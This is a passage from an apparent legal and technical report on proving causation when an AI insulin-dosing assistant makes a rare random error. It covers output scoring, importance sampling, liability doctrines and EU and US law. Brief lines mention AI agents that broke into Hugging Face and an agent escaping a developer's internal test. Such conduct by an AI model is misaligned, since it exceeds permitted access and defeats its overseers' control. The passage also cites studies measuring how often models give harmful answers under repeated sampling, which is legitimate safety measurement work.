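Real models can fail on individual requests at rates too low for a single run to reliably reveal. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests, such as one for help writing a deceptive email to obtain bank details. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always taking the most probable token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent. The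 study measured refusals, not insulin doses, but it shows that one safe answer is weak evidence that a model will always answer the same request safely.

The same researchers found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An expert who retypes "4 U" as "4 units" may therefore be testing an order that is much easier for the AI to interpret than the one the doctor wrote.

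Both sides also need to agree on what counts as an error before they start counting. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports failure rates under three definitions, based on 9,000 answers per model to 90 prompts. GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.1 per cent of its answers, while Gemma produced almost none but often failed to refuse, so a comparison between them depends on whether gibberish counts as a failure. In the insulin case, the developer wants to count only 40s and the patient every dangerous dose. Counting only 40s is right for deciding who wrote this number, but counting every dangerous dose is better for judging the product.

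### Scoring the recorded output

An expert with access to the model's weights can often avoid reruns altogether. The expert gives the model the original input followed by the recorded output, and at each position reads off the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next. Multiplying these gives the probability that the model would write exactly that text:

probability of the text = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

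This takes a single pass through the model, and nothing in it is random. The expert must apply the settings in use at the time. If a top-p setting excluded "0" after "4", the probability was zero, and a random draw cannot explain the 40.

Suppose that the score for "0" is 1 in 10,000, that staff make the same error once in 50,000 orders, and that another hospital program makes it once in 100,000. In a million orders like this one, the assistant would produce 100 wrong doses, staff 20 and the other program 10. The assistant's share would be 100 of the 130, or 77 per cent, which is enough for the patient to prove causation. If the score were one in a million, the assistant's share would be about 3 per cent, although the 1,000 clean reruns would look the same.

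If a log already shows that the assistant wrote the 40, the score helps explain why. A score of 1 in 10,000 suggests an unlucky draw. If the score is 1 in 3 on the logged input, but 1,000 reruns with today's chart all give 4, the input has probably changed.

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the expert then needs that reasoning too. Once a mistaken "40" appears in it, the model will copy the number into the order almost every time. If the expert calculated only the probability of the final line given that reasoning, a rare error would look almost certain.

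The probability of an exact text understates how often the model makes that kind of error. Suppose the chart reads "insulin lispro 40 units before lunch" when the dose should be 4 units. If the model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of adding the zero, and would then use this exact wording 40 per cent of the time, the probability of the exact text is only 1 in 25,000. That figure also leaves out other dangerous mistakes, such as 400 or 44. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in measuring how likely models were to give instructions for making dangerous chemicals. The paper notes that scoring one fixed sentence takes little compute but might not reflect the real likelihood of useful instructions. Scoring a single key word in the sentence instead gave higher probabilities.

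The probability of a model's exact output understates how likely the failure was, and the understatement grows with the length of the text. If a model writes a correct 200-token report and gives each token a 90 per cent chance, the whole report has a probability of about 1 in 1.4 billion. A developer could truthfully tell a jury that its model had a one in a billion chance of writing the text that injured someone, but the figure would be worthless because correct text can be just as improbable. An expert should instead measure the probability of the token where the error happened, or estimate how often the model makes that kind of error.

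Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate that wider rate more quickly. They alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often, sample from the copy, and reduce the weight of each bad answer according to how much less likely the original model was to write it. Suppose an altered dosing assistant writes a wrong dose one time in 10, and each of those answers is 1,000 times less likely to come from the original. In 500 samples, the expert sees about 50 wrong doses, each counted as one-thousandth of an error. The estimated rate for the original is therefore 0.05 errors in 500 samples, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling the original 500 times would probably produce no wrong doses.

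In tests, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Those tests covered harmful requests, flattery and invented facts, so an expert would have to show that the method also works for doses. The expert would also need access to the model's internals, which usually requires the developer's cooperation.

### What an expert needs from the developer

*Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) examines how much an expert could establish even with that cooperation. It uses three hypothetical cases, in which a street-cleaning robot hits a baby's pushchair, a delivery drone lands on a child, and a classroom robot injures pupils or makes a child dependent on it. In each case, the expert would need the technical documentation and the system's inputs, outputs and internal states from the minutes around the accident.

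In the drone case, the expert would first check whether the drone's list of detected obstacles includes the child. If the list omits the child, that is evidence of a detection fault. If it includes the child, the expert would examine the wind readings, rotor speeds, planned route and control commands to find out why the drone kept descending. But some drones might use one large model that turns camera images directly into rotor commands. Such a drone has no readable list of obstacles, so the expert may find correlations but no clear cause.

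The cleaning robot case includes a defence similar to the 1,000 reruns. The robot apparently failed to see a pushchair whose colours were similar to those of the advertising banner behind it. Fernández Llorca and colleagues note that the same robot might have behaved correctly in slightly different light, which the defendant could use as evidence. A court should give that evidence very little weight, because a correct run in different light shows that the robot can handle different light, which the claimant never disputed.

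They conclude that the law should ease the burden of proof on victims. Their cases support this for systems with no readable intermediate steps, but less clearly for a dosing assistant. A medication order is short, and an expert who has the full input, the recorded output and the weights can score it without understanding how the model works. Getting access to those materials is a bigger obstacle for the insulin patient than the difficulty of understanding the model.

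### Whether a precaution would have prevented the error

Proving that the assistant wrote the 40 does not finish the job, because even a safer assistant sometimes makes mistakes. Courts have faced this problem in toxic tort cases, where people sue over exposure to chemicals or drugs. Someone with cancer can rarely prove that a chemical caused it, but studies may show how much more common the cancer is among people exposed to that chemical. Experts turn this into the excess fraction, the share of cases among exposed people that would not have occurred without the exposure:

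excess fraction = 1 − 1/RR

For an AI system, the relative risk (RR) is the failure rate without the precaution divided by the failure rate with it. Suppose a missing precaution would have cut an assistant's wrong doses from 1 in 2,000 orders to 1 in 20,000. In 20,000 orders, the assistant would make on average 10 errors without the precaution and 1 with it. RR is 10, and the precaution would have prevented 90 per cent of the errors, so the patient wins on causation.

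A weaker precaution might have cut errors only from 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 20,000. In 60,000 orders, that would mean 3 errors instead of 5, so the excess fraction would be 40 per cent and the patient would fail the usual test. The fraction exceeds one half when RR exceeds 2, which is why lawyers speak of a "doubling of risk". A US federal appeals court applied this test in 1995 to claims that the morning sickness drug Bendectin had caused birth defects. Other courts treat doubling as helpful but not essential, and in *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011) several justices of the UK Supreme Court warned against relying too heavily on such statistics.

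The formula fits random sampling well. If an assistant adds the zero once in 2,000 runs, it does so when its random draw is above 0.9995. With a precaution that cuts the rate to 1 in 20,000, it would add the zero only when the draw is above 0.99995. The draw in the patient's case was above 0.9995, and nine-tenths of that range would have produced a 4 with the precaution in place. If the hospital's system saved its seed, the expert can recover the draw and replace the 90 per cent with a definite answer. The precaution would have worked if the draw was 0.9997, for example, but not if it was 0.99998.

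A court should ask how much a precaution reduces the risk of a wrong dose, not whether another draw would have given the right one. Almost any change to the assistant, even one extra word in its instructions, could have altered the calculation or the draw, and a new draw would almost certainly have given 4. If patients could prove causation this way, every trivial choice would count as a cause of the accident. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court rejected similar reasoning in *Berry v. Sugar Notch Borough* (1899), where a tree fell on a tram whose driver was speeding. At a lawful speed the tram would not have been under the tree, but the court did not count the speeding as a cause because it had not made a falling tree any more likely to hit him.

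The error rates need to be measured carefully. If an expert runs 100,000 orders with the strong precaution and 100,000 without it, there will be about 5 errors with it and 50 without it. The 95 per cent range for RR is then roughly 4 to 25, all of it above 2. The same test of the weak precaution would give about 5 errors with it and 8 without it. The range would be about 0.5 to 5, too wide to show whether RR is above 2. Forecasts made for safety testing are usually too rough to replace these tests. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the risk across 90,000, their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 per cent of the time. That may be accurate enough for deciding whether to release a model, but a court needs to know whether a ratio is above or below 2.

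Doubt about whether the assistant wrote the 40 reduces the patient's chances further. If there is a 77 per cent chance that it did and a 60 per cent chance that a precaution would have prevented the error, the chance that both are true is 46 per cent. The patient would win if the jury answered the two questions separately, but lose if it combined them.

### Greenland and Robins's objection

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins object that the excess fraction can understate the probability of causation because it counts only the extra cases. An exposure may also have caused or hastened illness in some people who would eventually have become ill without it, and the excess does not include those cases. A relative risk below 2 therefore does not prove that the exposure probably made no difference to a particular person.

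Error totals alone cannot show what share of an AI system's errors a precaution would have prevented. Suppose the precaution was better training, which would have cut errors from 1 in 12,000 orders to 1 in 20,000. In 60,000 orders, the released model makes 5 errors and the better-trained model makes 3. If those 3 are among the same 5 orders, better training would have prevented 2 of the 5 original errors, or 40 per cent. But retraining changes a model throughout, so the better-trained model may make its 3 errors on entirely different orders. Better training would then have prevented all 5 original errors, or 100 per cent.

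Scoring can narrow this range. If a better-trained version exists, the expert can measure the probability that each model assigns to the mistaken zero on the patient's own order. If that probability is 1 in 10,000 for the released model and one in a million for the better one, the relative risk for this order is 100 and the excess fraction is 99 per cent. This comparison also distinguishes a real improvement from the lucky redraw in the previous argument, because the better model is less likely to make the error on this order, whatever a single draw produces. However, the safer version may never have existed, and the patient can hardly afford to train one.

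Courts should therefore treat the excess fraction as a minimum. If a reliable estimate is above one half, the patient has proved causation. If it is below one half, the patient should still be allowed to show that the precaution would have helped with this particular order.

### Testing a filter on the recorded output

The patient can avoid most of this arithmetic by choosing a precaution that acts after the assistant has written the order. A dose-range check blocks or allows an order based on the written dose and the patient's details. The expert runs the check on the recorded dose of 40 and the patient's weight, diagnosis and previous doses at the time. If the check blocks the order, it would have prevented the error, regardless of whether the assistant would ever write 40 again.

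A filter of this kind only removes errors, so Greenland and Robins's objection does not apply. Better training, a lower temperature or clearer instructions would have changed the assistant's output itself, and the expert can only estimate the effect. For a patient harmed by a failure that cannot be reproduced, a missing filter is usually the best precaution to plead.

The patient can still lose if the check only alerts a pharmacist, because an alert prevents an injury only if the pharmacist acts on it. If pharmacists approve half of the wrong doses that the check flags, the chance that it would have prevented the injury is exactly 50 per cent, and the patient must show more than that. The developer will also object if the patient's expert designed the check after the accident, since anyone can write a rule that catches a known error. The expert should use a check that was available before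 the accident, or at least run the new one on thousands of earlier orders to show that it would not have stopped too many correct ones.

The filter may itself be an AI model that gives different answers on different runs. Reruns work well here because blocks are common. If the filter blocks the recorded order in 970 of 1,000 runs, the expert can estimate its success rate at 97 per cent, give or take about a percentage point.

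### Paying for a share of the risk

Under the usual rule, a patient receives nothing when the excess fraction is 40 per cent. At 90 per cent, the patient receives full compensation, even though one patient in ten would have been injured anyway. Under proportional liability, the defendant would pay damages in proportion to the probability that it caused the injury. New EU law instead lets courts presume causation in some cases.

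The case for proportional liability is mainly about incentives. Suppose, for simplicity, that every wrong dose injures a patient and every patient sues. In 600,000 orders, the two missing precautions would have these results.

| | Would cut errors from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 20,000 | Would cut errors from 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries without the precaution | 300 | 50 |
| Injuries the precaution would have prevented | 270 | 20 |
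| Injuries the developer pays for under the usual rule | 300 | 0 |
| Equivalent number under proportional liability | 270 | 20 |

Under the usual rule, the developer can omit the weaker precaution every year without paying anything, even if that precaution costs almost nothing. Proportional liability makes the developer pay for exactly the harm that its omission caused. This matters more for AI than for most products because one developer's omission affects very many similar decisions.

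Critics reply that courts exist to decide individual cases, and proportional liability gets nearly every payment wrong. In the first column, 270 patients deserve full compensation and 30 deserve nothing, but all of them receive 90 per cent. At $100,000 per injury, the underpayments and overpayments total $5.4 million. The usual rule overpays the 30 patients by a total of $3 million and pays the other 270 correctly. Proportional liability would also invite claims from people with a 5 per cent chance of being right, whose damages might not cover the cost of their experts, and it would make every award depend on a disputed percentage.

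Courts have mostly limited proportional liability to narrow groups of cases. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let women injured by the drug DES recover from its makers according to their market shares, because the women could not know whose pills their mothers had taken. That approach would not easily cover the insulin patient, because the possible causes are a model, a hospital program and a nurse, not several makers of the same drug. In Britain, the House of Lords held in *Barker v Corus* (2006) that employers who had exposed workers to asbestos should each pay only a share of the damages for mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. Parliament restored full liability for that disease within months, because sick workers lost part of their damages whenever one of the employers had gone out of business.

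Loss of chance reaches a similar result by redefining the injury as the lost chance of a better outcome, rather than the bad outcome itself. Washington's Supreme Court allowed such a claim in *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), where a late diagnosis had cut a cancer patient's chance of surviving five years from 39 to 25 per cent. The House of Lords rejected one in *Hotson v East Berkshire* (1987). A boy had injured his hip falling from a tree, and the trial judge found that the hospital's delay had deprived him of a 25 per cent chance of a good recovery. The Lords held that the fall had probably determined the outcome before he reached the hospital.

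That reasoning seems not to apply to a stochastic failure, because nothing about the insulin patient had settled the outcome before the software drew its random number. But loss of chance can yield very little when failures are rare. Measured before the order, the lack of the dose precaution reduced the patient's chance of getting the right dose by only 9 in 20,000, which would be worth $45 on a $100,000 injury. The court reaches the 90 per cent figure only by looking back from an error that has already happened. Patients who rely on loss of chance would have to persuade the court to look back, which amounts to asking for proportional liability.

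Proportional liability makes the most sense for large numbers of small harms, where statistics describe the whole group well. It is harder to justify for a single severe injury, especially if the developer could have kept the seed or the input and used it to establish whether the AI caused the injury, rather than only estimate the probability that it did.

### Proposed Rule 707 and rerun experiments

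In US federal courts, an expert who testifies about reruns must satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The judge must find it more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, and applies reliable methods reliably. The rule less clearly covers AI output that a party offers without an expert, for example through an employee who typed in a question and printed the answer. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same standards to that output.

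The proposal has stalled. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* quotes the version that the judiciary published for comment in August 2025, which covered "machine-generated evidence" other than the output of simple scientific instruments. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reported in May that most commenters found this term too broad. The committee narrowed the rule to artificial intelligence and added a requirement to notify the other side, but decided to consult technology experts before publishing it again. Its parent committee also took no action in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

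Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that no version of proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 could take effect for more than three years. According to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), the American Bar Association considers the rule redundant. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association disagree, and told the rules committee that parties are already using AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to consider whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

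Even if it took effect, Rule 707 would change little for most rerun experiments, because the side offering them will normally call an expert, whose testimony Rule 702 already governs. It might not cover a bare printout of 1,000 correct orders, because the developer would be offering the 4s as examples of how the assistant behaves, not as evidence of the right dose. The rule would matter more if a party used a second AI system to sort thousands of outputs into safe and dangerous, or to reconstruct the accident, and offered the results without an expert. Under the redraft, that party would ordinarily need an expert, though in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate.

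The draft note that accompanies the rule may be more useful than the rule itself. Under the note, judges should ask whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, what records it keeps and deletes, whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output, and whether the opposing party has access to it. Judges can already ask the same questions about reruns under Rule 702. A developer that offers 1,000 runs without a failure would then have to show that it used the same model version, settings and full input as on the day of the accident. It would also have to let the patient's expert do another 59,000 runs.

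## Laws that shift the burden of proof

Res ipsa loquitur and the malfunction doctrine let a court infer fault or defect, but rarely require it to. A legislature can turn the inference into a presumption, as the European Union did for product liability claims in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 directive that had no such presumptions. The injured person must still prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. But Article 10 lists five situations in which a court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, unless the defendant rebuts the presumption.

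### Which assistants the directive covers

Under the directive, software is a product whether it runs on the hospital's computers or the developer's, and the developer of an AI system is its manufacturer. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, exclude information, such as the content of an e-book, from what counts as a product. A developer could therefore repeat the argument from *Garcia* and call the 40 information. That argument looks weak here because, according to the recitals, software can cause damage "through its execution", and the assistant wrote the 40 while executing the task the hospital bought it for.

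The new rules cover products that companies first place on the EU market, or put into service, from 9 December 2026, so no court has interpreted them yet. The original text applied the new rules only to products launched after 9 December and the 1985 rules only to those launched before it, so neither directive covered products launched that day. The EU corrected the mistake in May 2026.

If the hospital has used the same assistant since 2025, the old rules apply, and lawyers disputed whether those rules covered software. An update that substantially modifies the assistant can bring it under the new rules. Unless product safety law sets a different threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way not foreseen in the original risk assessment, and also changes or increases the hazard. Replacing the language model could well qualify. But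 a developer that wrote "we will replace the model every six months" in its risk assessment could argue that it foresaw the change. The patient will need to know which version wrote the order and when the developer released it.

### What makes a product defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers what the public at large may expect, not what this patient or this hospital expected, and takes all the circumstances into account. Several of them matter for the dosing assistant:

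- Warnings do not make a defective product safe. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" would not protect the developer.
- The needs of the intended users count, and the recitals say that life-sustaining medical devices give rise to particularly high expectations. A tool that sets insulin doses is not far from that category.
- If a product exists to prevent damage, its failure to do so counts against it. A hospital might buy a separate dose-range check, and if that check let the 40 through, its maker would have trouble defending it.
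- A better version does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective. The patient cannot win just by showing that the next release writes 4 more reliably.

The recitals also build on the *Boston Scientific* ruling by allowing a court to find a product defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. If one patient proves that version 3.1 of the assistant is defective, later patients injured by version 3.1 may not have to prove the defect themselves.

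### Getting the developer's evidence

Most of the presumptions do little for the patient without the developer's records. Under Article 9, a claimant who has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that the directive does not define plausibility. The doctor's order for 4 units, the chart entry of 40 and proof that the hospital used the assistant to write its orders ought to be enough, because a claimant who could already explain the error would have little need for disclosure.

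The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets by limiting who sees them. To protect the model's weights, it might let the patient's expert score the recorded output on the developer's own computers. It can also require the developer to present technical evidence in a form that is easy to understand.

According to the recitals, the evidence can include documents that the defendant must create by compiling or classifying what it already holds. The patient could ask for a table of every tenfold dosing error that hospitals have reported, even if the developer has never compiled such a table. Asking the developer to run the order another 59,000 times is different, because the reruns would produce new evidence. A court that refused that request could still let the patient's expert run the tests.

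Article 9 covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". A developer that never saved the random seed cannot disclose it, so it does not breach the article. If the patient sues only the developer, the hospital is a third party, and whether the hospital must hand over its logs depends on national law. The developer can also request evidence from the patient, such as medical records from before the overdose.

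### The five presumptions

| What the patient must show | What the court presumes | Example from the insulin case |
|---|---|---|
| The developer failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | Defect | The developer withholds its error reports |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect | The assistant has no means of keeping a log that the law requires |
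| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances | Defect | A log shows that the assistant received 4 and wrote 40 |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link | The assistant tends to multiply doses, and the patient's blood sugar fell dangerously low |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the defect or the causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | Scoring gives a 77 per cent chance that the assistant wrote the 40 |

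The presumption for breaking a safety rule applies only to mandatory rules, so a developer does not trigger it by ignoring a voluntary industry standard or its own test plan. The missing log in the table is the EU's own example. It could matter a great deal for failures that cannot be reproduced, because a developer that left out a required logging function would have to prove that its product was safe and would lack the records that might have shown this.

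Even when a court presumes a defect, the patient still needs the causal link. The fourth presumption supplies it where "it has been established" that the product is defective. The better reading is that an unrebutted presumption of defect meets this condition, since its purpose is to settle the point, but developers will probably argue that the claimant must have proved the defect. If a presumed defect is enough, a developer that withheld its records could lose on both defect and causation after the patient had shown little more than a plausible claim and an injury. That is harsh, but the developer can avoid it by obeying the order to disclose its records.

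The defendant can rebut all five presumptions, but how much evidence this requires depends on national law. In Germany, a party rebutting a statutory presumption ordinarily has to prove the opposite. Defeating the inference known as *Anscheinsbeweis* is much easier, because the party only has to show a serious possibility that something else happened. A developer that showed a 25 per cent chance that a nurse mistyped the dose might defeat the inference but would not rebut the presumption.

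### Whether one wrong dose is an "obvious malfunction"

The directive does not define an obvious malfunction, but its recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. The stated rationale is that claimants should not have to prove a defect whose existence is "undisputed".

The EU treats an exploding bottle as an obvious malfunction, regardless of how many other bottles stayed intact. This weakens any argument by a developer that a system that writes 19,999 correct doses and one wrong one is performing as expected, and so has not malfunctioned. A malfunction is obvious when anyone can see that the product did something it should not have done, and people can see without an expert that writing 40 instead of 4 is wrong.

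The word "undisputed" gives the developer a better argument. If the patient has only the doctor's order and the chart, the developer can dispute that the assistant made the error. Article 10 requires the claimant to demonstrate that the malfunction caused the damage, and two documents with different numbers show only that an error occurred somewhere between them. A log that records both the 4 the assistant received and the 40 it wrote would show that the assistant made the error. The developer could still deny that the error amounts to a defect, but if a bare denial defeated the presumption, no claimant could use it. According to Jones Day, Sweden's draft law appears to allow the presumption even when the parties dispute the malfunction.

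One wrong output in thousands can therefore be an obvious malfunction if the task has one right answer and a record shows that the system produced the output. A missed tumour that competent radiologists also miss, or poor advice from a general chatbot, would rarely qualify. Claimants in those cases will need one of the other presumptions.

### Whether a good average rebuts the presumption

Suppose the developer proves that its assistant gets 1 order in 20,000 wrong, while staff who copy orders by hand get 1 in 1,000 wrong. The comparison is relevant because the court has to decide how much safety the public may expect, and few people expect a medical tool to be perfect. But if the comparison were enough to rebut the presumption of defect, the presumption would help almost no claimants. Almost every AI product on sale has an acceptable average error rate, and where the rate is too high, the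 claimant can use it to prove the defect without a presumption.

Ignoring averages altogether would bring back Geistfeld's perfection tax, under which the developer pays for every error, however good the system is. The directive comes closer to that result than American design law does, because it imposes liability without fault. Under its recitals, a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. The EU wrote that language about products that keep learning after sale, but a patient's lawyers will also quote it in cases about random errors.

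For a dosing tool, a good average should not be enough by itself, because it can hide a missing dose check or a weakness on one kind of order. The 1,000 correct reruns would help the developer even less. Evidence about the event itself, such as a keyboard record showing that a nurse typed the 40, would help far more than either.

### When proof is excessively difficult

The fifth presumption was clearly written with AI in mind. A court deciding whether proof is excessively difficult should consider whether the technology is complex (the EU's example is machine learning) and whether the claimant would have to explain how an AI system works internally. The patient has to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but doesn't have to prove that difficulty or explain which features of the assistant cause it.

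It is less clear whether irreproducibility alone is enough. Article 10 refers to difficulties "in particular" from technical or scientific complexity, so other sources of difficulty could also count. A developer may argue that proof isn't difficult, because an expert can score the recorded output. That argument is good if the developer has handed over everything the expert needs, and the patient should then have the output scored, but it fails if the developer has deleted the old model.

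The patient must then show that the defect or the causal link is "likely". According to the recitals, the usual standard of proof often demands a high degree of probability, and applying it here would make the right to compensation ineffective. The lower standard could decide the case in Germany, where the judge must be convinced. A German judge might not be convinced by a 77 per cent chance that the assistant wrote the 40, but that probability would surely meet the "likely" standard.

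In Ireland, the ordinary civil standard is already "more likely than not", so the presumption adds nothing there if "likely" means the same thing. But under the recitals, the defect need only be "a likely cause" of the damage, which could include a cause with a probability below one half. In the earlier example with only a 45 per cent chance that the assistant made the error, the patient would lose under the ordinary standard but could win if an Irish court counted 45 per cent as likely. The court may well refuse, because that would be a large change to make through one undefined word, and the EU says it wanted to avoid reversing the burden of proof.

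### Defects that science could not discover

Article 11 lets a developer escape liability by proving that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This is the development risks defence that failed in the English blood case. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a developer cannot rely on its own engineers' ignorance of the defect.

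Few stochastic failures should pass this test. Researchers know that language models sometimes write a wrong digit, and enough reruns would probably reveal even a rare error. As in the blood case, the developer should not escape liability just because nobody could have known which order would go wrong. The defence is more likely to succeed when the type of failure is new, for instance if a model behaves safely in every kind of test known at the time and fails only on a trigger nobody had thought of.

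Even then, the developer may later lose the defence. The recitals refer to knowledge during the whole time the product was within the manufacturer's control, and a developer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. If researchers publish a test for the new failure a year after launch, the developer can hardly ignore it. Article 11 itself is less strict. It refers to knowledge at launch "or" during the period of control, so a developer will argue that ignorance at launch is enough.

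A manufacturer also normally escapes liability if the defect probably arose after it launched the product. That defence is not available for defects caused by software or updates within the manufacturer's control, so the developer cannot escape liability for the 40 by blaming its own update. It could blame the hospital for rewriting the assistant's instructions without the developer's consent. If that change was substantial, the hospital may count as the manufacturer.

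Member states can keep existing laws that exclude the development risks defence if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. They can also introduce new exclusions, but only for specific product categories and for reasons of public interest. A state that wanted developers to pay for undiscoverable defects in medical AI could try to introduce such an exclusion.

### Which countries have passed the new rules

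A directive takes effect through national laws, and many states are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in late summer that Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. According to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), Germany's parliament passed its act on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October. Austria's justice ministry published a draft in October, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. At least four of the 27 states had their laws in place by early December, and others may have finished during the autumn.

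The delay matters because people generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. In a state that misses the deadline, courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows. A court may be able to interpret "product" to include software, but it probably could not read five presumptions into a statute that contains none. The patient might have to sue the state for failing to pass the law.

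Member states may not make the rules stricter or more lenient except where the directive allows it. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues report in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025) that differences have appeared anyway. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that Finland and Sweden both dropped "excessive" from the phrase "excessive difficulties" in their drafts.

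| Country | Difference in the national law or draft | Effect on the insulin claim |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | No development risks defence | The developer pays even for an undiscoverable defect |
| Finland and Sweden | Proof need only be difficult, not excessively difficult | The fifth presumption is easier to obtain |
| Denmark | Courts can order new documents compiled from existing information | The patient can ask for a table of past errors |
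| Finland | Disclosure orders cover only the presentation of existing evidence, and courts cannot enforce them with fines | The presumption of defect becomes the main penalty for withholding evidence |
| Germany | Keeps the development risks defence, except for genetically engineered products | The developer can use the defence |

Reed Smith doubts that member states may lower the difficulty threshold, because the directive does not expressly allow it. A Swedish patient who wins because of a lower threshold could face an appeal over whether Swedish law conflicts with EU law.

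### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The new rules do little for a patient who complains that the hospital used the assistant carelessly. A hospital that only uses a product is not its manufacturer, so the patient has to sue it under national negligence law. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help with negligence claims against both developers and users.

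Under that proposal, a court could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presumed a breach of duty if the defendant refused. It could also have presumed that the defendant's carelessness caused the AI system's output. The patient would first have had to prove the carelessness, show that it was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and prove that the output caused the injury. For systems that were not high-risk, the court would have applied the presumption of causation only if it considered the link between the carelessness and the output excessively difficult to prove.

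The presumption would have addressed one of the worst problems in a negligence claim over a random error, which is proving that the developer's negligence caused it. Suppose the developer skipped a test that would have led it to prevent 40 per cent of wrong doses. The patient cannot show that skipping the test probably caused the wrong dose, but under the proposal the developer would have had to show that it did not. Where the standard of proof is "more likely than not", the developer could have done so, because 60 per cent of the errors would have happened anyway. Where the judge must be convinced, 60 per cent would probably not have been enough. The proposal would not have helped the patient prove that the assistant, and not a nurse, wrote the wrong dose.

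The Commission announced in its February 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not foresee agreement. The withdrawal was part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the EU more competitive, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. The argument resumed in a parliamentary debate in October 2026, when Socialist and Green members called for new AI liability rules and Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. Kokalari's answer doesn't address the patient's problem, because rules on how companies must build AI systems do not settle who has to prove what after an injury.

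Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, wants a liability act that also covers testing and development. The 2024 directive leaves a gap there because manufacturers are not liable under it for products they have neither placed on the market nor put into service. A person harmed by an AI agent that escaped from a developer's internal test would probably have to rely on negligence.

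### The United States and the United Kingdom

American claimants already have broad rights to the other side's documents, so a rule like Article 9 would add little for them, but they lack the mandatory presumptions. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim for harm from AI systems and define those systems as products. The Act would remove the argument that a chatbot is a service and weaken Google's argument that changing outputs are unsuited to product liability.

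The bill would do less to ease the burden of proof. The patient would still have to prove the case to the ordinary civil standard, and a design claim would generally require showing that a reasonable alternative design existed. The insulin patient could meet that requirement by pointing to a dose check, but would still need evidence that the assistant wrote the 40. The bill has not become law and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

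Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a narrower liability framework after his company's agents broke into Hugging Face. It would apply to companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, so it would not help a hospital patient.

In Great Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still applies the rules of the 1985 directive. The Act defines a product as goods or electricity, which leaves the status of downloaded or hosted software in doubt, and it contains none of the new presumptions. English courts order disclosure, so a patient in Liverpool could obtain many of the same documents as one in Berlin, but would then have to use them to prove the defect. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, began reviewing in 2025 whether the Act suits AI and other digital products, but only Parliament can change it.

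Northern Ireland is an exception because it also has to implement the new directive by 9 December 2026, as CMS's *Transposition Time* explains, although Faegre Drinker found no significant progress there by June. Once Northern Ireland implements the directive, a patient in Belfast could rely on a presumption of defect that would be unavailable to a patient in Liverpool injured by the same version of the same assistant.

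## Who pays when no one could have prevented the failure

Suppose the developer of the dosing assistant took every reasonable precaution. It trained the model on well-labelled orders, tested it thoroughly and added a dose-range check. The hospital used the assistant as the developer intended. One order in 20,000 still gets past the check with the wrong dose, and the patient's dose of 40 is one of these errors. The injury costs $100,000.

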